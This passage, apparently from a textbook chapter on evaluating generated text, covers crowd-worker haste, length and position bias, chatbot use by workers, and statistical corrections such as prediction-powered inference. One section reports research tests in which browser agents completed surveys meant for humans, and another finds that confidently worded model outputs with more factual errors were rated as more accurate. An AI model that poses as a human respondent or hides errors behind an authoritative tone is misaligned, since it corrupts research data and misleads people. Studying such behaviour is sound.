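Some workers can't have read the stories they rated. Mechanical Turk's records overstate working time because people accept several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between one submission and the next. By this measure, one worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story took only 22. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically took less than 40 seconds per story. When the researchers removed these workers from one group, its average coherence score for the human-written stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33. The hurried workers had been giving good stories middling scores, which narrows the gap between good and bad stories.

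Hiring teachers as raters also costs less than is often assumed. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with Mechanical Turk workers, $187.50 with teachers the researchers knew, and $262.50 with teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork.

### What untrained readers look at

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a machine had written each of five texts. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than chance.

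GPT-3's recipes may have been as good as the human ones, so the workers' failure to tell them apart isn't necessarily a bias. Their explanations are more revealing. Nearly half the points they made were about form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter were about content. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer, while others took them as a sign of a machine. A reader who judges mainly by grammar and tone will struggle to rank modern systems, which seldom make mistakes in either.

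Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training with new workers. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%. Three practice texts, each followed by the answer and an explanation, raised it to 55%, and practice with pairs of human and machine texts raised it to 53%. Only the three practice texts made a statistically significant difference overall, and their effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

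The practice texts shifted workers' attention from form to content. The share of their comments about content doubled from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. This shift is useful in a study of quality, and the practice added only 50 cents to a payment of $1.25 per worker. But workers who look at the content still need to know or find out whether it is correct.

### Confident mistakes

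Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Workers on Prolific then marked the errors in the texts. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 of the texts, about 60 in each style. This table leaves out texts where the model refused to answer.

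| Instruction to the model | Texts with a factual error, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers and the researchers ranked the first three rows in opposite orders, with the workers rating the authoritative texts most accurate and the researchers rating them least accurate. The researchers' percentages are rough, since 24.6% of 60 texts is only about 15, and the researchers knew what they hoped to find. Still, the workers reported barely a tenth as many errors as the researchers in the authoritative texts and more than half as many in the cautious ones, and a few doubtful cases can't explain a difference that large.

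Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to hide errors too, but it didn't. In the simple texts, the workers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did, and in the complex ones about a quarter as many.

Too little time probably explains part of the problem. The instructions told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but workers earned 60p per pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

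Workers' general impression of a text also affects their answers to specific questions about it. The study showed some texts with the wrong prompt, which made them irrelevant but no less accurate. Workers reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these texts, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

Asking about errors before asking for an overall score helps a little. People who first went through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than those of people who had not seen it. Error span annotation uses the same order. But an overall score can reflect only the errors the judge has noticed, and the workers here had missed most of the errors.

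A better remedy is to have specialists check the facts as a separate task, or to have workers compare the text with a list of facts, so that fact-checking doesn't depend on impressions. Workers made this comparison for the restaurant descriptions in *RankME* and agreed well on informativeness.

### Why longer answers win

People tend to choose the longer of two answers. In Huang, Wang and colleagues' *RSI Arena* (2026), visitors asked questions, compared the answers of two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better one. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares people with LLM judges in several languages, people judging relevance in Hindi chose the longer response 85.6% of the time.

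*PARIKSHA* (2024), another multilingual study, reports only a slight preference for longer answers. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until the texts became repetitive.

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a higher win rate for them doesn't prove that annotators are biased. A bias would be a preference for extra words that add nothing, and a win rate can't distinguish that from a preference for useful information.

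### Correcting a ranking for length and style

The usual correction is to add length to the Bradley–Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it for the best-known site where the public votes on chatbots. (The post first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024).) The chance that system i beats system j becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ + γz))

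Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the systems' strengths, as before, and z is the relative difference in length between their two answers:

z = (length of i's answer − length of j's answer) ÷ (sum of the two lengths)

Dividing by the sum makes a 20-word difference count for more when the answers are short. For answers of 40 and 20 words, z is 0.33, but for answers of 520 and 500 words it is 0.02. The program estimates γ, the effect of length, from the same votes it uses to estimate the strengths. A variable included in a model in this way is called a covariate.

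Suppose System A beats System B 45% of the time when their answers are equally long, and 60% of the time when A's answer is twice as long. With equal lengths, z is 0, so the gap in strength is ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = −0.20. With A's answer twice as long, z is 1/3 and the log-odds are ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41. The extra length therefore adds 0.61 to the log-odds, so γ is 0.61 ÷ 1/3, or about 1.8. If A nearly always writes twice as much as B, it will win nearly 60% of their comparisons and rank first on the raw votes, but B will rank first after the correction.

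The estimate relies on the few comparisons in which A's output was no longer than B's. If there were none, the program would have to take γ from other pairs of systems, on the assumption that length affects every pair in the same way.

Li and colleagues also included the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text, though length had the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), where programmers compare code written by language models, a similar correction for length and response time hardly changed the leaderboard.

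*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied the method to 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots. A typical difference in the amount of bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 19%, which would turn an even contest into a 54% chance of winning. The increase fell to 11% after length, vocabulary and sentence structure were added to the model. Long answers tend to have more bold text and more lists, so the model has to divide the effect among features that usually occur together.

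If the fuller analysis had not given each model its own strength, its figure for bold text would have been 29% instead of 11%, because models that people like for other reasons also use more bold text.

With few votes, the separate effects of bold text and length are hard to estimate. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting within about two weeks, with roughly 800 usable votes in the first and 1,100 in the second. The coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01 between rounds, while the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. The margins of error overlap, so people's tastes may not have changed. Correcting for these effects can still decide which chatbot comes first. In the first round, the correction cut the leader's margin over the runner-up from 21 points to one.

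### Does the correction remove something readers value?

The length correction uses only word counts, so it treats useful detail and padding alike. Suppose an answer about a medicine is longer because it warns the patient to eat first. If readers choose it for the warning, the model still attributes part of the win to length and lowers its estimate of the system's strength, as it would for a system that pads its answers with pleasantries.

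Zilinskas and colleagues tested this objection by comparing the raw and corrected rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use people's votes, in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. If the correction removed mainly bias, the corrected ranking should match the tests better. It matched slightly worse on all seven. For the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation across 38 models was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after a correction for formatting, and 0.64 after the full correction, which also covers length and language.

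The differences for the formatting correction are small enough to be due to chance. The tests are also an imperfect check, since a model can be good at mathematics and still write padded answers. But the results don't support the common assumption that a corrected ranking is closer to the systems' real ability. The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Among the shorter answers, a typical difference in length raised the odds of winning by 45%, compared with 6% among the longer ones. This also fits the idea that readers want the extra content, since they would lose interest in more once an answer was complete. However, the pattern could also arise because extra words are easier to notice in a short answer.

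A correction can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Developers had trained some on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, but these models could develop the opposite bias and score a short wrong answer above a correct one.

An experiment could settle the matter by showing readers the same content in different lengths and formats. Li and colleagues wanted to run trials of this kind, and Zilinskas and colleagues call for one. Until someone runs one, it makes sense to publish both rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. The raw ranking estimates which system people choose. The corrected ranking estimates which they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting, provided the model is right. Neither measures accuracy, so an evaluator who cares about accuracy has to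 check it directly.

### The order on the screen

Order is much easier to deal with than length because the evaluator controls it. Suppose two systems are equally good, but annotators choose the first answer 60% of the time. If System A's answer always comes first, System A will seem better. If the evaluator randomizes the order for each comparison, each system will win about half the time, and the position bias becomes noise that averages out.

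An evaluator can also estimate the size of the position effect by adding a constant to the strength of whichever answer comes first. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) treats position as another covariate, like home advantage in sport.

People may need randomised answer order less than language models do. Compar:IA's votes showed no sign of position bias: the answer in the first position won 49.94% of those that picked a winner. The LLM judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first position in every language and on every criterion. When the English pairs were shown in both orders, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 18.9% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in only 2.2%. However, Compar:IA's visitors had asked their own questions and presumably wanted to read both answers. A tired crowd worker might be less careful, so randomising the order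 is still worthwhile, and it takes no extra effort.

### Judges who see a reference

Showing judges a reference can help or mislead them. In the study by Karpinska and colleagues, workers could see from the human story how good a story could be, and nobody expected GPT-2's version to resemble it. But judges who don't read a translation's source language have to check the translation against the reference, so they may mark down a correct translation because it is worded differently.

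The annotator's scores would then have the same faults as an edit count. This may be why BLEU scores matched those of monolingual judges more closely than those of bilingual judges, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

To measure how much a reference biases judges, an evaluator could randomly split them into two groups and give each group a different but equally good reference for the same outputs. Any systematic difference between the groups' scores would come from the references. The simplest remedy is to hire bilingual judges and show them the source text without a reference. If that is impossible, showing two differently worded references would at least make clear that neither is the only right answer.

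### When a chatbot answers for the worker

All these remedies assume that a person is reading the texts. Veselovsky and colleagues, cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated early on that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. In the survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had seen answers from a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them.

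*A Penny for Your Prompts* surveyed workers in July and August 2025 and found far more suspected model use on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. The researchers recorded copying, pasting and typing. They flagged anyone who both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open question, or admitted using a model.

They also tried some countermeasures. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to promise not to use AI and flagged none of them. Without the request, they had flagged only four of 50, so the difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting for 51 people. At least 27.5% still seemed to be using a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

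Two older checks gave mixed results. Suspected users did worse on a simple comprehension question (67% correct, against 91% for everyone else), perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. Checking for fast work would not have caught them, since they typically took longer than the others.

Pairwise judgements are harder to protect from chatbot use than written answers. Workers can copy two outputs into a chatbot, ask which is better and click on the one it picks. They never paste anything back, so neither of the pasting rules would catch them. One way to catch them is to ask for a short written reason with some of the choices.

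Chatbot answers also look like good data by the usual measures. In the survey, the suspected answers had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.35 for the others. If many workers consult the same model, they will agree with one another, and a method like Dawid and Skene's will rate them as the most reliable. The results will then be presented as human judgement but contain the model's biases, including any preference for the first answer.

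Browser agents, which can complete a whole survey by themselves, are the newest version of the problem. In February 2026, the researchers tested three agents, with 90 attempts each. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary survey, but none of 30 when the survey included a request for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed 21 and 7 of 30, respectively. When asked whether AI had helped with the answers, Claude and Perplexity's agent nearly always said it had.

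It therefore seems worth telling visitors that the task is for humans and asking at the end whether they used AI. However, the researchers gave the agents only short, simple instructions. A worker who wanted to cheat could write more careful ones, and the agents change every few months.

### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Some disagreement between judges should stay in the data because it reflects different preferences rather than mistakes. One way to identify it is to ask whether a judge would change her answer if somebody showed her what she had missed. A worker who trusted a confident but wrong recipe probably would, but a reader who finds long answers tiresome would not.

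Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers meet to discuss the 60 stories on which they disagreed most, leaving out enjoyment because it is a matter of taste. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating, which is annotator noise. In other cases, one teacher lacked background knowledge that the story required. They also disagreed about slang that suited a story but broke the rules of formal grammar. Each had a reasonable view of what "grammatical" meant, so the question was ambiguous, and clearer instructions would have fixed it.

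After talking, the teachers agreed on 80% of the stories. The remaining differences came from how strict each of them was. (Two colleagues in a meeting may also agree out of politeness, so 80% is probably on the high side.)

Krippendorff's alpha for the three teachers' enjoyment scores was about zero, so they didn't agree on which stories were enjoyable. Yet on average they gave the human stories 3.69 and GPT-2's 2.96. Individual tastes can differ this much while the average still favours one kind of text.

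The same preference can be a bias in one study and a legitimate taste in another. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.17 million answers on the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Popular answers stood out more for their emotional appeal and memorable phrasing than for explicit reasoning. This finding is useful to people who want to write answers that others enjoy, but it is also a reason not to rely on votes to judge which answers are correct.

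Averages can also hide disagreement among readers. If half of readers always prefer brief answers and half always prefer detailed ones, a brief system and a detailed one will each win 50% of their comparisons, the same result as if nobody could tell them apart. Asking each person to judge several pairs would distinguish the two cases, because readers with a fixed preference would keep choosing the same system.

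### Would a second crowd agree?

The most direct way to test a human evaluation is to repeat it with new people. Karpinska and colleagues had three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers rate the same 200 human stories on three weekdays, at the same time of day and with the same entry requirements. The average relevance score was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Another group gave GPT-2's stories an average of 3.44. The human stories were therefore clearly more relevant than GPT-2's according to the first group's ratings, but no different according to the third's. For enjoyment, GPT-2's stories scored slightly higher than the human stories did on the first day and much lower than they did on the second.

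Each average came from 600 ratings, but most workers rated only one or two stories while a very few rated more than half of them, so one strict or careless person could move the result. Limiting how many stories each worker can rate, as Karpinska and colleagues recommend, should make a repeat of the experiment more likely to agree with the original.

Expert evaluations have given more consistent results in the few cases where they were repeated. Three other teachers, recruited on Upwork, also rated the human-written stories higher for coherence, relevance and enjoyment, and agreed with one another more than the first three had. In Kocmi and colleagues' translation comparison, the second group of experts ranked the systems almost exactly as the first had.

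Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's raw ranking with that of LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) for 49 models on both public voting sites, and found a rank correlation of 0.79. Language doesn't seem to explain why the correlation wasn't higher, since it was 0.78 when they used only LMArena's votes on French conversations. Two large crowds with different questions therefore broadly agree about which chatbots they prefer, but not closely enough to settle the order of models with similar ratings.

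However, a second set of Prolific workers hired by Hosking and colleagues on the same terms would probably have trusted the authoritative texts too. Finding the errors required judges with the time and motive to look things up.

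## When a biased metric beats a noisy crowd, and how to combine them

A second crowd can disagree with the first by chance, while a biased metric repeats the same error every time. Whether the crowd or the metric is more accurate depends on the size of the metric's error and how many people the evaluator can afford to hire.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many points better System A is than System B on a scale from 0 to 100. For each input, she subtracts B's score from A's, and then she averages these gaps. The expected error of the average has two parts:

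expected squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is how far the average would still be from the true gap with unlimited data. The variance comes from the limited sample and equals the squared standard deviation of the gaps divided by the number of items.

Suppose people have no bias, but their score gaps have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 100 items, the expected squared error of the average gap is 30² ÷ 100 = 9, so the average is typically off by about 3 points. A metric on the same scale has a bias of 2 points, but it can easily be run on thousands of items, so its variance is close to zero and its squared error is about 4. The metric is more accurate until people have scored 225 items, since 900 ÷ 225 = 4.

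Often the evaluator only needs to know which system is better, and a metric's bias does no harm to that choice until it is larger than the gap between the systems. If A is really 3 points better, a metric that is off by 2 points will estimate the gap as 1 or 5, so it will still rank A first. People scoring 100 items would pick the wrong system about 16% of the time. If A is only 1 point better and the metric's bias favours B, the metric will rank B first however many items it scores, while people scoring 100 items will be wrong about 37% of the time.

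### What happened with real translations

Wei and Jia (2021) made this argument in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, using four years of WMT data. The data covered 261 systems translating into English, which formed 1,324 pairs, with about 1,300 to 5,600 human judgements per system. They simulated repeating each evaluation by resampling the existing outputs 10,000 times. This let them separate the mistakes a metric makes by chance from those it would make even with unlimited outputs.

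| Method | Pairs in the wrong order, as observed | Wrong even with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| TER | 18.4% | 17.3% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| BLEURT (learned, 2019 data only) | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| chrF | 12.4% | 10.5% |
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| A repeat of the human evaluation | 6.5% | 0% (assumed) |

TER, the only edit distance of the five, had the largest bias. Nearly all of its errors would remain with an unlimited test set, so a developer gains little by computing it on more sentences.

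The human evaluation did better than every metric, but it used thousands of judgements per system. Its error rose with fewer judgements, and at about 600 per system it was no more accurate than BERTScore. TER makes more mistakes than BERTScore, so fewer human judgements would be enough to match TER.

Wei and Jia calculated that even a "perfect annotator", who always gives a translation the average score that people would give it, would need 300 judgements per system to match BERTScore. This is because some sentences are harder to translate than others, and any sample may contain too many easy ones. In the 2019 data, individual scores had a spread of 28.8 points. Noise in the judgements accounted for 21.4 points and real differences between translations for 19.3 (the squares of the spreads add up). Removing all the noise would therefore cut the number of judgements needed by a little over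 half.

Human evaluation becomes impractical when systems are very close in quality. Wei and Jia calculate that reliably detecting a one-point difference would take at least 10,000 judgements from a perfect annotator, and the top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of one another. BERTScore found a significant difference in more than half of the pairs for which the human scores showed none. This significance means only that BERTScore would rank the two systems the same way on another test set, and that ranking could still be wrong.

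Wei and Jia found no such advantage for metrics on summaries. In data where experts had judged 100 summaries from each of 17 systems, no metric came close to the experts, however few of their judgements were used. ROUGE, one of the two best metrics, put about 30% of system pairs in the wrong order.

### Why nobody can rely on the metric alone

The comparison with 225 items is possible only because the example gives the metric's bias. In practice, an evaluator can't know the bias for two new systems without human scores for them. Wei and Jia's error rates are averages over many pairs, so a metric that is right about 90% of pairs may still be wrong about the pair she is comparing, for instance because one system words its translations more freely.

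Wei and Jia also treat the average human score as the truth. Crowd workers and researchers rated how well each translation expressed the meaning of an English reference. If these judges tended to mark down unusual wording, that bias would count as part of the truth, and a metric that shared it would look better than it should. Wei and Jia acknowledge that a different method of collecting judgements can change the ranking, and they cite a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues in which some metrics agreed with professional linguists better than crowd workers did.

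If the crowd is also biased, for example towards confident answers, it needs more items to beat the metric. With a bias of 1 point, the crowd's squared error over n items is 1 + 900 ÷ n, so it needs more than 300 items rather than more than 225. With a bias of 2 points or more, the crowd never beats the metric.

### Correcting a metric with a few human scores

An evaluator can combine the two by running the metric on every item, having people score a random sample, and using that sample to correct the metric. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and showed how to calculate confidence intervals that are valid whatever the quality of the predictions (here, the metric's scores).

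In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimate = average metric gap on the unscored items + average of (human gap − metric gap) on the scored items

Suppose people score 100 of 1,000 items. On those 100, System A leads by an average of 3 points in the human scores and 5 in the metric scores. On the other 900, it leads by an average of 4 points in the metric scores. The estimate of A's lead is 4 + (3 − 5) = 2 points.

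The same calculation can start from the human average of 3. The metric's gap was one point larger on the 100 scored items than on the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to favour System A, so we subtract one point to get an estimate of 2.

The estimate stays unbiased because the metric's bias cancels out. If the metric gave A an extra 10 points on every item, its average would rise by 10 on the unscored items and the correction would fall by 10. More generally, any bias in the metric cancels on average because the scored items are a random sample, so the metric's average gap differs between the two sets only by chance.

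The cancellation depends on random sampling. In WMT's 2025 competition, people scored only the inputs whose translations differed most according to chrF. A correction calculated from those inputs might not suit the others.

A second danger is training the metric on the same human scores the evaluator uses to correct it. The metric will fit those items unusually well, so the correction will be too small. She could set aside some of the human scores for training, but that leaves fewer for the correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a method that gives more precise results than splitting the data this way. Metrics already trained on earlier years' scores, such as COMET-22, don't have this problem with new data.

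### How many human scores it saves

Correcting a poor metric can add more noise than it removes. The usual solution is to multiply the metric's gaps by a number λ (lambda):

estimate = λ × average metric gap on the unscored items + average of (human gap − λ × metric gap) on the scored items

The evaluator ignores the metric when λ = 0 and gets the simple version above when λ = 1. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so she can choose the value that gives the smallest variance.

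If there are plenty of unscored items, nearly all the variance comes from the second term. Write σₕ for the spread of the human gaps, σₘ for the spread of the metric gaps and ρ for the correlation between them. Each scored item then contributes a variance of:

σₕ² − 2λρσₕσₘ + λ²σₘ²

This is smallest when λ = ρσₕ ÷ σₘ, where it equals σₕ²(1 − ρ²). The metric has removed a share ρ² of the variance, and since variance is proportional to 1 divided by the number of items, the evaluator needs that much less human scoring for the same precision:

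saving ≈ ρ²

A correlation of 0.4 reduces the number of scored items needed by 16%, so 84 give the same precision as 100. Halving the number needed takes a correlation of 0.71. With fewer unscored items, the saving is multiplied by their share of the total, so the 16% saving falls to 14.4% when 100 of 1,000 items are scored.

A badly chosen λ can make the estimate's variance higher than using no metric at all. If the two spreads are equal and the correlation is 0.4, the best λ is 0.4, and λ = 1 would raise the variance by 20%. *PPI++* (2023) points out this weakness in the original method and solves it by estimating λ from the data. The right λ also converts between scales, so the metric can run from 0 to 1 while people score from 0 to 100. Even a metric that tends to rank outputs backwards can help, because λ can be negative.

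In the example at the start of this section, a metric with a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the squared error at 100 items from 9 to about 7.6. The biased metric alone has an error of 4, which the combined estimate needs 189 items to match, but the combined estimate doesn't require knowing the bias in advance. Measuring the bias first would require the same human scores, since the correction term is itself an estimate of the bias.

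### Why the savings were small in 2018

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already tried the idea under an older statistical name, control variates. They collected about 10,000 judgements from Mechanical Turk on systems that summarised news articles or answered questions, and estimated each system's average quality. Adding a metric reduced the number of human judgements needed by only 7–13%.

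They also proved that no other unbiased method could do better in the worst case with the same metric and the same judgements. Larger savings would have to come from a better metric or less noisy judges. Their result amounts to this formula:

saving = ρ² ÷ (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the score an output would get from unlimited judges, and γ is the noise variance of single judgements divided by the variance in real quality. (The earlier formula has no γ because its ρ is the correlation with the noisy scores themselves.)

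For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1.00, so the workers' noise was as large as the real differences between summaries. A perfect metric would then only halve the number of judgements needed, because people would still have to establish the general level of the scores, and their ratings would still be noisy. γ fell to 0.36 when workers corrected the summaries instead of rating them and the researchers counted the edits. However, the amount of editing a summary needs does not measure the same thing as its rating.

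The metrics were the other weak point. For one question-answering system, ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was 0.31, which with a γ of 0.95 gives a saving of about 5%. ROUGE rarely gave a high score to a wrong answer, but it gave low scores to about three quarters of the correct ones. One system correctly defined onomatopoeia as "the naming of a thing or action by a vocal imitation" of its sound, but scored 0.23 because the reference used other words. For a question about when a pregnant woman can first feel the baby move, the reference answer was "37 to 41 weeks", which is wrong, and two systems that gave the same answer got a perfect score.

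### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Win, draw and loss verdicts need a different correction. In *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) estimate how often a metric picks each system when people prefer system A, when they prefer system B and when they have no preference. They then use these rates to infer the human verdicts from the metric's verdicts.

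As a simplified example, suppose there are no draws, and the metric picks A for 70% of the items on which people prefer A and 40% of those on which they prefer B. If people prefer A on a share p of all items, the metric will pick A on a share 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p). If the metric picks A 52% of the time, p is therefore 40%, so people prefer B on most items even though the metric favours A. Correcting the metric's share in this way also magnifies sampling error. An error of 3 points in that share changes the estimate of p by 10 points. Deriu and colleagues' model accounts for this uncertainty and for uncertainty in the error rates, which differ between pairs of systems.

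Without correction, the tested metrics led to the same conclusion as the human evaluation for only about half of the system pairs. The most common error, in 23–33% of pairs, was a significant difference in metric scores where the human scores showed none.

The full procedure collects human judgements in batches and stops collecting them for a pair once there is a clear winner. On average, it needed 40% of the judgements in the original evaluations, compared with 43% without a metric, so most of the saving came from stopping early on the easy pairs. Metrics helped most with chatbots, where they reduced the share from 59% to about 50%, and made almost no difference for translation, where the share was about 34% with or without them. Even a simulated ideal metric would have lowered the average only to 38%.

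However, in 35% of all the translation pairs, the early-stopping procedure declared a winner although the full human evaluation had found no significant difference. Deriu and colleagues suggest that the additional metric ratings may have revealed real differences. But the figure was also 35% when they used no metric, so that can't be the whole explanation. Repeated checking probably contributed. When two systems are equally good, an evaluator who runs an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

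### Which metrics save the most

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applied prediction-powered evaluation to comparisons between translation systems. It used six WMT datasets with 11 to 17 systems each, and calculated each metric's saving in human annotation as its squared correlation with the gaps in human scores between systems, averaged over all pairs of systems.

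| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

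On the first four datasets, BLEU saved between 0.3% and 1.4% of the human scoring, while the best metrics saved 9% to 19%. In a study that would otherwise need 1,000 English–German items, BLEU would save 13 of them and MetricX 155. BLEU's 0.3% for English–Chinese is barely above the 0.1% for a control that gives random scores. The lack of spaces in Chinese probably explains part of this low saving, as a version of BLEU that splits text into smaller pieces saved 3.9%. The metrics didn't include a plain edit distance, and TER's larger bias in Wei and Jia's data doesn't show how much scoring TER would save, because a constant bias has no effect on the saving.

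A metric can rank systems well and still save little human work. For Czech–Ukrainian, the version of BLEU that splits words agreed far better with the human ranking than the LLM judge GEMBA did (0.912 against 0.777 in soft pairwise accuracy), yet it saved less work (5.5% against 6.9%). Ranking depends on each system's average score, whereas the saving depends on how well the metric's scores reflect which items a system did unusually well or badly on. chrF's good system-level results in 2025 and 2026 are therefore no evidence that it would save much human work.

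Gao and colleagues checked the method by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 scored items and 800 unscored ones from the full data. With GEMBA alone, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained the true gap close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

On five of the six datasets, having people score both systems on the same inputs saved more human scoring than using the best metric did, because the difficulty of each input largely cancels out. Using separate inputs for each system increased the variance of human-only comparisons by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Metrics also help less when the inputs are the same. Their average correlation with human scores was between 0.27 and 0.43 for single translations but between 0.17 and 0.25 for the gaps between two systems'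 scores, perhaps because metric scores partly reflect how hard a passage is for every system.

### LLM judges

The same correction works when the metric is an LLM judge, and it is now often used that way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that such judges tend to give similar scores and avoid the ends of the scale. Such a judge will understate the gap between a good system and a bad one. With a few human scores, the evaluator can estimate a λ above 1 that widens the gap again. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score is for the whole list.

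Recent LLM judges may save much more than the metrics Gao and colleagues tested. In WMT's 2026 results, the best judge had a correlation of 0.736 with the human gaps on single segments, and squaring that gives an estimated saving of 54%. This is probably too high, because WMT pools all pairs of systems, so the correlation also reflects how well a judge separates strong systems from weak ones. In Gao and colleagues' data, the best metrics' actual savings were between about half and nearly all of the squared pooled correlation. If the same held in 2026, the saving would be between 28% and 51%. That is a rough calculation across different datasets, but even its lower end is well above anything in the table.

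### The danger of very few human scores

The guarantees behind these methods assume a reasonably large sample of human scores. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with only 20 scored items, using a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate. When the metric correlated strongly with the human scores (0.7), the standard prediction-powered test had a false positive rate of up to 12.3%. The rate was still 10.4% when the scores followed a normal distribution, so the shape of the score distribution was not the main cause. With a correlation of 0.3, the rate was 7–9%.

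The test uses the same 20 items to estimate λ, the correction and the margin of error. By chance, the metric will sometimes fit those items too well, which makes the margin of error too small. The ordinary test on human scores alone estimates fewer quantities, and its false positive rate never rose above 5.9%.

Gao and colleagues address this with a permutation test. If the systems are equally good, each item's gap is equally likely to favour either one, so the test randomly flips the signs of the gaps 1,000 times and recalculates the whole estimate, including λ, each time. A difference is significant only if few of the random versions produce one as large. The false positive rate stayed close to 5% in every simulation. However, the test is slightly less likely to detect real differences, and it assumes that the gaps are spread symmetrically around their average.

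Small samples also make it hard to plan a study around the expected saving. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels a given precision requires, and recommends keeping expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health. Any such calculation needs an estimate of the correlation, usually from a pilot study. If a pilot with 50 items finds a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.61, so the true saving could be anything from 2% to 37%. An evaluator who needs a conclusive result should plan to collect the full number of human scores and treat whatever the metric adds as extra precision.

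## Counting the edits people make to a draft

Human scores are expensive partly because someone has to read every output just to score it. People who use a program's drafts already read them, and the changes they make before sending a message or publishing a translation show what they thought was wrong. An evaluator can count these changes by computing an ordinary edit distance between the output and the user's corrected version, instead of a reference written without seeing the output.

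Suppose a pharmacist corrects the two outputs for the medicine leaflet. She adds the missing "not" to "The patient should take this drug before eating", which is one edit for nine reference words, a score of 0.11. "Patients must eat before they take this drug" needs no edits, so its score drops from 0.78 to 0, and the safe instruction now scores better than the dangerous one.

### Correcting translations in order to score them

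The 2006 paper that introduced TER also introduced this version of it, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER):

HTER = edits between the output and its corrected version ÷ average number of words in the original references

Snover and colleagues kept the original references in the denominator because editors could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections.

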